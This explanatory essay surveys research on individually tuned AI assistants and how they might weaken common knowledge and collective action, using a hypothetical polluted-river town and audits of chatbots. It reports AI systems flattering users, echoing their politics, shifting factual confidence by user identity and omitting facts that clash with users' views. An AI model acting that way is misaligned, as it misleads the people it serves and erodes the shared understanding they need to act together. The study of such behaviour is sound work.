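# Individually steerable AI assistants and a society's ability to act together

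## What is the worry about giving everyone their own tuned assistant?

A steerable assistant is an AI assistant whose answers and actions a user can tune to their own values and preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant as an artificial agent that people address in ordinary language and that plans and carries out actions for a user, in line with what the user expects. The tuning may come from settings, from the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, or from the system's guesses about the person. All of these count as personalisation, whether or not the user asked for them. Steerable assistants could give people more control over the AI they use, but some researchers fear that they will make it harder for people to do things together once everyone has one, which is so far a hypothesis.

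In a hypothetical river town, a factory upstream starts releasing something into the water, and the fish are dying. Four households ask their assistants what to do. A mother whose past conversations show that she likes practical advice and can't stand politics gets a comparison of water filters. A man who works at the factory gets a careful account of how unreliable the early measurements are. A retired teacher who donates to environmental groups gets a draft complaint to the regulator, and a couple about to sell their house get tips on timing the sale. All of these answers could be true, and each suits the person who asked. But the households are working on four different problems, none of them knows what the others were told, and the factory keeps polluting the river.

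### Three ways to serve people who disagree

There are good reasons to build such assistants. AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, is harder when people want different things. The usual training method collects people's ratings of answers and fits a model to roughly their average. Gârbacea (2026) gives an example in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, which serves the 40% badly. Someone in the minority on formality, length and level of detail is served badly on all three.

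Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, set out three ways a language model could do better, and researchers still use their scheme:

- Overton pluralism: the model lays out the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time.
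- Steerable pluralism: the model takes on a particular value, school of thought or group perspective, and its answers faithfully reflect it.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

If townspeople asked about the river, an Overton model would give them all much the same list of options: filters, a complaint, a lawsuit, talks with the factory, and more tests. A distributional model would suggest suing in about three answers out of ten if three in ten townspeople wanted to sue. Neighbours might well get different replies from it, but only by chance, whereas a steerable model's reply would depend on who was asking.

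All three have known weaknesses. An Overton model can give fringe views undue weight, and a distributional one repeats harmful opinions if enough people hold them. Steerable models require somebody to decide which perspectives are acceptable, and broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a change in a model's output after it learns something about the user doesn't prove that the new answer represents the user's perspective. The factory worker may be getting a cliché of what factory workers think.

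Sorensen and colleagues name customisation as an important use of steerable models, and their definition lets a model reflect several attributes at once. An individually steerable assistant is the extreme case, in which the model reflects one person's perspective. Gârbacea argues that such assistants benefit people with unusual preferences and leave nobody else worse off, and reports that personalised models beat generic ones by 15–30% on LaMP, a set of personalised language tasks. But Gârbacea concedes in the same paper that if everyone uses a differently tuned system, "shared reality and common knowledge may erode", and does not measure this effect.

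### What acting together takes

The town can clean up its river only if enough residents focus on the same problem, know that others are focusing on it too, and contribute.

Because attention is scarce, a town can only deal with a few problems at a time. Its public agenda is the short list of problems that many people think it should deal with now. All four households asked about the river, but that doesn't put the river on the agenda, because one of them is thinking about filters and another about house prices.

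Something is shared knowledge if everyone knows it, whether or not they know that others do. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the emperor's new clothes. Every townsperson could see that the emperor was naked, so this was shared knowledge, and it became common knowledge when a child blurted it out. If two people sit together and watch a dark cloud come in, each can see that the other sees it. That is usually enough for common knowledge, and nobody has to work through an endless chain of "she knows that I know". Philosophers and economists have defined the idea in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* lists separate definitions from the 1970s by Stephen Schiffer,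 Robert Aumann and Gilbert Harman.

An example from Geurts (2024) fits personal assistants almost exactly. Betty emails Fred to say she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had emailed them together, her visit would have been common ground between them. The joint email would have been a public signal, meaning that everyone receives it and knows that the others do too. The separate emails are private signals, which people receive without knowing what anyone else received.

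Tuned assistants could therefore cause trouble even if they told everyone the same true things. If all four households had learned from their assistants that the river was poisoned, each would still have learned it privately. If everyone knew that a generic assistant gave everyone the same answer, that answer would be close to a public signal, because the factory worker could guess what the teacher had read. Once people know that answers vary with the user, they can no longer rely on that guess.

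People can also fail to contribute, for two different reasons. In a coordination problem, each person wants to act only if enough others do too. Many residents might be willing to accuse the town's main employer at a public hearing if a hundred neighbours joined them, but nobody wants to do it alone. They lack assurance about each other, which common knowledge helps provide. In a free-rider problem, everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each person gains more by leaving it to the rest. An independent laboratory test, for example, benefits the whole town, including those who didn't pay for it, so even a resident who knows exactly what everyone else knows may prefer to keep the money. A conditional pledge, which binds only if a stated number of others also act, can help with both problems, as long as people hear about it and believe it.

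Personal assistants could undermine coordination because their answers are private, which threatens the assurance that coordination depends on. They could also encourage free-riding through the advice they give. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a neighbourhood fireworks show that people can see well from the street without a ticket. They argue that an assistant that serves only its user may treat not paying as the rational choice, and that such assistants would give many people a powerful way to pursue their own interests without the norms and concern for reputation that usually restrain them.

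### The chain of claims

The worry is a chain of four claims. Assistants give different users different answers. Those answers differ in facts and priorities, not only in tone. People then have fewer reference points in common. As a result, they act together less, or less well. If any one of these claims is false, the argument fails.

The most forceful version of this worry comes from two biologists, Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, in *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, a December 2024 opinion essay in Scientific American. They object to what they call personalised alignment, in which an AI model learns what a user knows, likes, values and wants, then finds and repackages information to match. Bergstrom and Ogbunu suggest that people have until now shared their filter bubbles, the information environments that algorithms narrow to suit a user, and that personalised models will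 give each person a private one. They reason that when a model can write an article for almost nothing, there is no need to show the same article to two people. They imagine an Ohio State football fan whose picture of college football no longer matches anyone else's, not even that of other Ohio State fans. If the same happens in politics, they write, "we will be utterly incapable of making fruitful collective decisions", because no shared understanding of the world will be left.

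That last step is far too strong for the support it gets. The essay has a mechanism and a vivid example but no data, and it treats less shared understanding as if it were none. It also mixes two fears. One is that companies will use these systems to sell things and hold attention. The other is that people will lose shared understanding even in what Bergstrom and Ogbunu call the best case, where the assistant works purely for its user. Only the second counts against steerable assistants as such. Bergstrom repeats the argument with Jevin West in an online lesson, *Your Own Private Truman Show*, which also allows that personalised AIs might never take off, because people may want something more authentic.

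Gabriel and colleagues are more careful, and more specific about how this would happen. Developers train assistants on human feedback, and an assistant with access to a user's behaviour may learn to give partial or ideologically slanted answers because those match what the user expects. Users then become more settled in their views and harder to correct. Across society, this could worsen what they call epistemic fragmentation, "a breakdown of shared knowledge" in which people hold conflicting pictures of reality and don't engage with each other's beliefs. They present this as a risk to anticipate, and a page later in the chapter they warn of nearly the opposite, that heavy reliance on assistants could make the ideas people come across more alike.

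Later writers have taken the idea further. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a breakup into isolated pairs of one human and one AI as one of three possible futures. In *Filter Babel*, Sarkar (2026) imagines a woman called Maya whose media are all made by an AI for her alone. A colleague mentions a documentary about the 1996 Everest disaster. Maya has seen one too, but it was made for her, and she doesn't bother to ask whether it was the same film. Sarkar fears that even the meanings of words would come to depend on experiences nobody else has had, and that AI translation between people would hide the loss of shared meaning.

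Each claim in the chain can be questioned, including how much assistants really differ between users, and evidence on this dates quickly. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) wrote that most language models were generic and that it was unclear whether personalisation would increase polarisation. They added that even generic models showed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user even when this makes answers less accurate, so answers could vary between users without deliberate tuning. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe developers working to tailor answers to user profiles, and warn that users could end up in "epistemic silos" they never chose.

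Little is lost if the mother and the teacher get the same facts in different styles. Gârbacea would keep factual accuracy the same for everyone and let style, tone and emphasis vary. But varying the emphasis is less clearly harmless. Whether an answer about the river opens with filters or with next week's council meeting may decide what the user does next.

People also have common reference points that don't come from assistants. Everyone can see the dead fish on the riverbank. Sarkar accepts that wars, pandemics and economic shocks will still confront everyone, but worries that people will interpret them through privately made frames. Neighbours also talk to each other, and Ye and colleagues argue that common ground can grow through many small conversations as well as from public announcements. In their simulations, however, it was more likely to splinter when there were more competing versions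 to pass on.

Fewer reference points also might not lead to less joint action, because people can work together for different reasons. The mother might come to the hearing for her children and the couple for their house price, and they would need to agree on little besides the date. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that assistants could even help people act together, by mediating between them and strengthening the weak ties that a new movement needs to get started.

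### Why alignment researchers ask

Much alignment research aims at AI systems that do what their users or designers want. Giving every household a well-tuned assistant would meet that aim, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this isn't enough. They say economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because those systems can't run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want. People as a group can lose their say in this way even if every AI follows its instructions correctly.

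Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice the problem and act together to stop it. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their wealth to shape policy and opinion, and they think AI could give states so much influence over culture and behaviour that everyone else would find it harder to coordinate. They also expect people to experience culture increasingly through AI intermediaries that select, interpret and personalise it. They think this isn't obviously bad in itself but would leave people less able to steer culture.

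This argument rests on mechanisms and historical parallels, such as oil states that answer less to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. It is mainly about AI replacing human labour and thought, and personalisation plays a small part in it, so it can't establish that tuned assistants divide towns. If they do, the argument gives more reason to worry, because people would have to act together to reverse such a drift.

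## How much control does a tuned assistant give its user?

People can steer an assistant by writing instructions or rating its answers, but assistants also adjust to things their users never meant as instructions. Whether this tuning counts as user control depends on who made the adjustments and whether the user would approve of them after some thought.

### How tuning works

The simplest way to tune an assistant is with a written instruction. If the mother in the river town writes in her settings that she wants practical advice and no politics, the software puts that sentence before every question she asks, without changing the model. This affects the answers because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it.

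Memory works in much the same way. The software keeps notes on earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) points out that some models can now read enough text at once to include a whole user profile.

With inference, the system works out preferences the user never stated. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the evidence it can use: what people write, how they behave, and facts such as age and education. In one of the survey's examples, a business consultant complains that an explanation of quantum computing is too theoretical, and later prefers practical tips on travel and public speaking. When the consultant asks about blockchain, the system chooses an answer that compares it to a shared notebook rather than one about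 cryptographic hashing.

The fourth method changes what the model aims for. Developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. A personal assistant needs a reward model that predicts one person's ratings. In the simplest version that Guan and colleagues describe, developers list some qualities an answer can have and rate each answer on each quality, in the same way for everyone. Those ratings are the r's below. The p's record how much this particular user likes or dislikes each quality, from −1 to 1. The reward R for an answer is then:

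R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

Here are some invented numbers for two residents of the river town, with only two qualities:

| | Comparison of water filters | Guide to the council hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for practical detail | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Rating for political content | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reward for the mother (likes practical detail 0.9, politics −0.8) | 0.73 | −0.27 |
| Reward for the retired teacher (likes practical detail 0.3, politics 0.9) | 0.36 | 0.96 |

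The assistant would learn to tell the mother about filters and the teacher about the hearing. The formula doesn't account for what their neighbours hear. It also treats tastes as fixed, although Guan and colleagues note that the same person may want a professional tone for a technical question and sympathy in a casual chat. In their framework, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness come first, and personal preferences apply only within those limits.

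ChatGPT lets users personalize it through written instructions and memory. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test in which political statements entered through these features changed ChatGPT's answers to unrelated questions. People can also pick a product for its politics. For example, xAI has marketed its chatbot Grok as "not woke". Even so, Guan and colleagues described the main chatbot services as one-size-fits-all in 2025.

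### Asking for it and having it guessed

Kirk and colleagues compare a tuned assistant to a bespoke suit, which helps most the people who aren't of average build. They expect users to finish tasks in fewer attempts and to get answers that fit what they already know. A tuned assistant could also respect values that the default ignores. For example, an earlier system described a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like. People who can change how an assistant behaves may also come to feel that it is theirs.

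The same paper has a longer list of risks. Users might come to depend on the assistant, treat it as human, or tell it too much. It might feed their existing biases or reduce them to a stereotype. For society, Kirk and colleagues list better service for people with disabilities and speakers of neglected dialects as a benefit, and echo chambers and weaker social cohesion as risks. They drew the list from earlier research, much of it on social media and recommender systems, and don't rank the items by likelihood or severity.

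Several of these risks depend on how the tuning happens. Users who state their preferences know what they asked for, but stating them takes effort, and the people whom the default serves worst have to put in the most. Inferring preferences takes no effort from users, but the system has to profile people who may never have agreed to it. Kirk and colleagues think explicit choice has another drawback, which is that a system that learns from a user's ratings narrows what she sees more than one that infers her traits. They do not claim that users would endorse the outcome on reflection, least of all when the system has guessed their preferences.

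Andrew Hall, a political economist, applies this distinction to politics in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. In one example, a user asks a chatbot whether the state should restrict gender-affirming care for minors. The chatbot remembers that the user supports trans inclusion and gives the best case against restrictions. The user agrees and never learns that several European countries have tightened their guidelines. Hall would prefer that the chatbot give a neutral answer, then offer a menu of openly ideological ones. He has built a rough prototype that does this. The user may still read the same slanted text, but will have chosen it. Hall doesn't know how often people would use the menu.

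### When companies compete for each user

Companies that provide assistants have aims of their own, which we have ignored so far. For example, a drug maker that gives doctors a diagnostic assistant would like them to prescribe its drugs. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition can protect users even when no company shares their goals.

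In their model, each provider first commits to a conversation policy, a rule for how its assistant will reply given what it knows and the conversation so far. Each user then compares the policies open to her, chooses a provider, talks to its assistant and acts. Her payoff depends on her action and on the state of the world, such as what is in the river. A provider's payoff can depend on what all the users do.

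The main result needs a condition that Collina and colleagues call Weak Market Alignment, which has two parts:

- Each provider's payoff is roughly a sum of separate pieces, one per user, and each piece depends only on that user's action and the state of the world.
- Each user's payoff is roughly a weighted sum of the pieces that different providers attach to her, with no negative weights.

Suppose one provider gains if the mother buys the filter that removes the most poison, whatever its price, and another gains if she buys the cheapest filter, even if it is useless. She wants a sensible balance between poison removal and price, so a mix of the providers' aims matches hers, though neither provider shares her aim.

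If providers can offer each user a separate policy, this condition protects everyone. In every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider can gain by changing its own policies, each user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what the relevant providers all know. To see why, suppose the mother is doing clearly worse than that. Either provider could attract her by offering the ideal policy, and nobody else's behaviour would change, because nobody else would see the offer. In equilibrium neither provider gains from doing so, so neither of their pieces goes up when she switches. But her payoff is a weighted sum of those pieces, so it can't go up either, which contradicts the assumption that the ideal policy is better for her.

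If each provider must offer everyone the same policy, the guarantee can fail. In the counterexample, two providers know the state of the world, and two users, a mother and a teacher, don't. Each user gains a lot by acting on the truth and very little by playing safe. Provider A gains a little if the mother acts on the truth but, say, three times as much if the teacher plays safe. Provider B's interests are the reverse. With separate policies, A would inform the mother and B would inform the teacher. With one public policy, telling either user means telling both, so each provider prefers to reveal nothing and both users stay ignorant.

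This is one equilibrium of a game that Collina and colleagues constructed as an example, so it doesn't show that generic assistants usually fail. They also prove that a single shared policy can serve everyone well under the stricter condition that some providers' payoffs are weighted sums of the users' payoffs.

Collina and colleagues tested whether their conditions are realistic using OpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions and the answers different groups of Americans gave. They treated groups such as conservatives as the users and language models as the providers. A group's payoff from an answer was the share of its members who chose it, and a model's payoff was the probability it assigned to that answer. Weighted mixes of several models matched the groups better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the fit. Very conservative respondents were the hardest ideological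 group to match. Errors were about 30–40% larger for the stricter condition.

I wouldn't rely much on this test to draw conclusions about real markets, because the models weren't competing. The test also measured average errors, while the theorem requires a limit on the worst ones.

 More importantly, a company's commercial interests may look nothing like its model's guesses about survey answers.

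The theorem also assumes that users can tell which assistant serves them best. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, offers some support. Its chatbot argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, partly because the subject rarely came up. Users of an openly persuasive version found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it. So people may well leave an assistant that pushes against them once they notice, but they have less reason to notice one that errs in their favour.

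The model leaves out the most important feature of the river town, which is that going to the hearing is worth the mother's while only if enough neighbours go too. In the model, each user's payoff depends only on her own action and the state of the world. The proof relies on this assumption, because it lets a provider change what the mother hears without affecting how well anyone else does. Each user also sees only her own conversation, so everything she learns from it is a private signal. The theorem therefore has no bearing on coordination. It would still hold if every resident got excellent advice on filters and house sales while the factory went on polluting.

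### Does steering amount to control?

It isn't obvious what a well-steered assistant should do, even for someone acting alone. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, asks which version of the user a personal adviser should serve. It could hold her to the values she started with, or follow her values and ambitions as they change. If she wants to give up meat but eats some that a generous host serves her, she may have slipped, or she may have changed her mind. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem, and thinks an adviser can handle it only by reasoning with its user, pointing out where her behaviour conflicts with her stated values. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether she slipped or changed her mind, because people give one in either case.

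People seem to like assistants that agree with them in the moment. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 1,000 participants talked to assistants with assigned opinions and personalities, and found those that shared their opinions more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching personalities made little or no difference, though introverts trusted introverted assistants less.

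Hall adds that people prefer chatbots that share their politics even though these leave them less informed, but gives the finding one sentence and no figures. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) offers a plausible mechanism. It models an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its user feels, so the AI slants its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who recognise the slant can correct for it, but they still learn less because the advice varies less with the facts. Users who don't recognise it mistake the flattering part of the advice for information. The distortion matters most when people's political preferences and beliefs conflict, as they would for a factory worker who wants the factory to be innocent but suspects that it isn't.

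Experiments make the problem look less serious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots that drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning outlets. Trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's politics clashed with the user's, but trust also shifted when the chatbot was wrong. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports the result in its title for ordinary chatbots. The claim that agreeable chatbots leave people less informed therefore has little support so far. However, headlines are usually either true or false, and a tuned assistant can also mislead by choosing which true things to mention.

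People also rate neutral answers highly. Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer collected 180,126 comparisons of chatbot answers to thirty political prompts, according to the Hoover Institution. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and Independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers without a slant, although partisans rated answers that leaned their way higher than others did. Hall suspects that people are torn between wanting neutrality on reflection and liking to hear that they are right. That may be so, but rating an answer in a survey is very different from using an assistant for a year.

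### Signs of lost control in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for loss of control in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one of their examples, which could come from the river town, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment, and the comment fails to express their position.

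Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using AI models to grade each conversation. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% in those about society and culture, and below 1% in those about software development. Signs of actual harm were rarer still, at 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These two figures are probably underestimates, since people who never realise they were misled don't return to report it.

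In most of the worrying cases, users were directing the assistant. They asked it to judge a partner or script a message, and it did. In cases involving the user's beliefs, the assistant usually confirmed what the user already suspected and seldom made things up. Some users sent messages it had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation in isolation. It doesn't compare tuned assistants with untuned ones, so it can't show how much personalisation adds to the problem. Its findings on ratings are more relevant to tuning. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-ups than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a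 false belief, presumably because the belief still seemed true to them.

A reward model trained on one person's ratings would learn from these signals. Training on everyone's ratings doesn't reliably solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts designed to draw an assistant into taking over. Selecting the answers the model scored highest barely changed how often replies were disempowering.

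Shared training does make some failures easier to spot. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and users and researchers soon noticed that it had begun to flatter people and echo their assumptions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and promised to rely less on short-term feedback. Users could compare their experiences because they were all talking to the same model. That would be much harder for someone whose own ratings had slowly trained an assistant to flatter them.

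## Do assistants already tell different users different things?

AI assistants already tell different users different things, at least about politics. Their answers differ mostly in how they frame an issue and which side they take, and less often in what they present as fact. The evidence comes from audits, in which researchers pose as different users, ask a chatbot the same questions and compare the answers.

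Two answers to the same question can differ in four ways:

- Tone: the factory worker gets a gentler reply than the teacher, with the same content.
- Framing: the worker's answer treats the river as a dispute over measurements and the teacher's treats it as a crime, or each answer takes its reader's side.
- Choice of facts: both answers are true, but only the teacher's mentions next week's hearing.
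- Factual claims: the worker reads that the factory probably isn't the source, and the teacher reads that it is.

Differences in tone matter least here, while conflicting factual claims would do the most damage, because the two neighbours would arrive at the hearing with different beliefs about what had happened.

### Simulated partisans talk to ChatGPT and Grok

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, had a DeepSeek model play users who argued with OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. It played five characters, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, each in a cranky, a curious and a sympathetic version. The characters never named their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it. Bisbee and colleagues ran each combination of character and tone 100 times and measured which news sources the chatbots recommended, how far they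 agreed with the user, and how confident they were about facts.

The assistants recommended very different news sources to different characters. Of Grok's recommendations for outlets that the media-rating company AllSides places on the right, 95% went to the two conservative characters, and 81% of its recommendations for outlets on the left went to the two liberal characters. ChatGPT showed the same pattern, but it recommended liberal and centrist outlets to a wider range of characters, while Grok recommended Fox News to a wider range.

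To measure agreement, Bisbee and colleagued told each character to persuade the chatbot, and to end the conversation with one code word if it succeeded and another if it gave up. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots ended up agreeing with the user's starting view in 60–90% of conversations. This result is less striking than it sounds, because the character itself decided whether the chatbot had agreed, and many of the views were easy to accept. For example, the mainstream conservative believed that elections should be secure and trusted by both parties, and the mainstream liberal believed that American elections are well run, so a chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself.

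A second test of agreement used software that scores how close two texts are in meaning. Replies were closer to the messages they answered than to messages the same character had sent in other conversations on the same topic. But any relevant reply would be closer to the message it answered, even if it disagreed with that message.

The third measure is the most relevant to common ground. After each conversation, the character asked how confident we can be, from 0 to 100, that humans cause global warming, that the 2020 elections were secure, and that vaccines don't cause autism. The answers varied with the character's politics. Grok's varied most on the elections, though its average stayed at about 80 or higher for every character.

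The characters also asked some factual questions that called for an answer in words. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a flat "no" to the extreme conservative about 60–70% of the time and to the centrist and liberal characters more than 85% of the time. The softer answers typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence, so the extreme conservative generally got the same conclusion but more often with room for doubt. ChatGPT said no to practically everyone who asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, and its account of what causes global warming didn't depend on the user's politics either.

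### How fast tailoring starts, and how far it spreads

Tailoring seems to start early and grow slowly. Replies became closer in meaning to the user's messages as a conversation went on, but similarity rose by only 0.0016 per turn, or about 0.02 over fifteen turns. Typical scores were between 0.65 and 0.80, where 1 means identical. Most of the increase came from conversations with the extreme conservative, where similarity was lowest at the start. Similarity was also slightly higher on topics that came up later, which suggests that the chatbots carried over information from earlier topics.

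The answers also differed on questions unrelated to politics. Bisbee and colleagues had the characters ask for restaurant and book recommendations. The most left-wing of the five characters got 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations for health-food restaurants, compared with 20% under an equal split. But recommendations for bars, Italian food and American food hardly varied, and differences in restaurant recommendations won't stop a town from acting together.

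The differences in book recommendations are more serious. Grok recommended the left-wing writers Thomas Piketty and David Graeber only to the progressive. It recommended conservative authors to the extreme conservative over 90% of the time, and to the progressive less than 4% of the time. ChatGPT was more even-handed with some liberal authors, such as Michelle Obama, but it sent 66% of its George Orwell recommendations to the right-wing populist. These counts cover about half of the recommendations, because Bisbee and colleagues classified the politics of only 61 frequently recommended authors.

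To see whether anything similar happens with real people, Bisbee and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 English-language conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They listed 60 pairs of terms that refer to the same thing but belong to different political camps, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". In 7,674 political conversations, they scored the user's wording and ChatGPT's wording separately, from −1 for all liberal terms to +1 for all conservative ones. When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average, and this hardly changed after controlling for the topic.

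The figure rose to 0.42 in comparisons between different conversations by the same person. Many users switched between liberal and conservative vocabulary from one conversation to the next, and ChatGPT switched with them. This suggests that it was responding to the wording of the conversation rather than to who it thought the user was. People also naturally answer a question in the terms in which it was asked. The WildChat result is good evidence that framing varies in real use, but it doesn't show that users got different information.

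### Taking the user's side

Another way to run an audit is to skip the conversation and tell the model who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, did this with six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 30,990 answers to questions from political surveys. On 500 questions that divide American voters sharply, they checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or of Republicans:

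| Who is asking | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| "A progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "A conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

These are large differences for a change of one sentence. The models' answers shifted eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive on a finer measure that compares the whole spread of answers. Törnberg and Schimmel think this is because the models already answer as if an unidentified questioner leans left. When they asked the models what the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time for an unidentified questioner and 87% for a declared progressive. A model that starts near the left end of the scale also has little room to move further left, which may contribute to the gap. Either way, two users with opposite politics would get opposite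 answers to many of these questions.

Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil found the same tendency in a larger set of models, according to *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026). They tested 21 models with a left-wing user, a right-wing user and a user of unknown politics, and all 21 shifted their answers towards the user's politics. Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano shifted most and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B least, and model size alone didn't explain the ranking. Answers differed more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. La Banca doesn't give the size of the shifts, so they're hard to compare with the American results.

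MIT researchers collected 16 million chatbot answers about an election and concluded that models "can be sensitive to steering" (Fortune, 2025). One of the researchers, Cen, suggested that chatbots should start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and then let the user shape it. This would at least give everyone the same starting point.

Survey questions come with a fixed list of answers, which pushes a model to take a side, while in ordinary conversation it can decline. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested models in conversation, which makes it the most informative of these audits about opinions. Timoneda registered the plan in advance and ran 7,500 conversations with six systems. In each, a scripted user chatted for seven turns, usually revealing a randomly assigned view on the topic, then asked a direct question and pressed twice for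 an answer. Two of the tested systems also scored the replies from 0 to 10, but the main results held when Timoneda used either one's scores alone.

The table shows the results for abortion and climate change. On abortion, 0 means it should always be illegal and 10 means it should always be legal. On climate change, 10 is the scientific consensus.

| System | Abortion answers that took a position | Average position on abortion, lowest to highest across user groups | Climate: strong sceptic | Climate: strong believer |
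|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 4.8 to 8.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 0.1 to 8.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 6.7 to 8.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.1 to 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | moderate | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | none | 9.5 | 10.0 |

GPT-5.5 nearly always answered the abortion question. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. The other five assistants usually declined, so the wide range for DeepSeek comes from the minority of its replies that took a side. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. Timoneda points out that a user who gets no answer can't know that someone else got one.

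Assistants that declined the direct question hadn't always stayed neutral earlier in the conversation. By the user's last message before the question, DeepSeek's replies already averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals.

All six systems were much less cautious about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and leaned towards the user's taste. Timoneda concludes that their caution about politics is a policy, not an inability to adapt. That caution can also vary by political topic. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek answered most users and largely agreed with them, while Claude declined 96% of the time whatever the user's view.

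A chatbot that has worked out a user's politics doesn't necessarily tailor every answer to them, though the book and restaurant results could suggest it does. After the abortion question, the scripted users asked each system to guess their overall politics, and all six did this fairly well. But when the users then asked about gun control, which hadn't come up before, only Grok's answers followed their views on abortion.

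### Choosing which facts and problems to mention

A public agenda depends most on which facts and problems chatbots bring up at all, and this is where there is the least evidence. According to La Banca, the Brazilian researchers found that tailored answers were factually accurate but left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's politics. In the river town, the worker might therefore never hear about a second round of water tests.

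*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, an audit of ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, comes closest to the agenda question. Pelin Karadal and Dilara Keküllüoğlu gave GPT-4o a conservative or a liberal profile, each with four statements about guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, and asked it, among other things, to name the three biggest problems in the world. When they put the profiles in custom instructions, the conservative one got geopolitical conflict, economic instability, and technological disruption with misinformation, while the liberal one got climate change, global inequality and the decline of democracy. When they put the profiles in memory, both got roughly the same three problems (war, inequality and the environment), but war came first for the conservative and climate change for the liberal.

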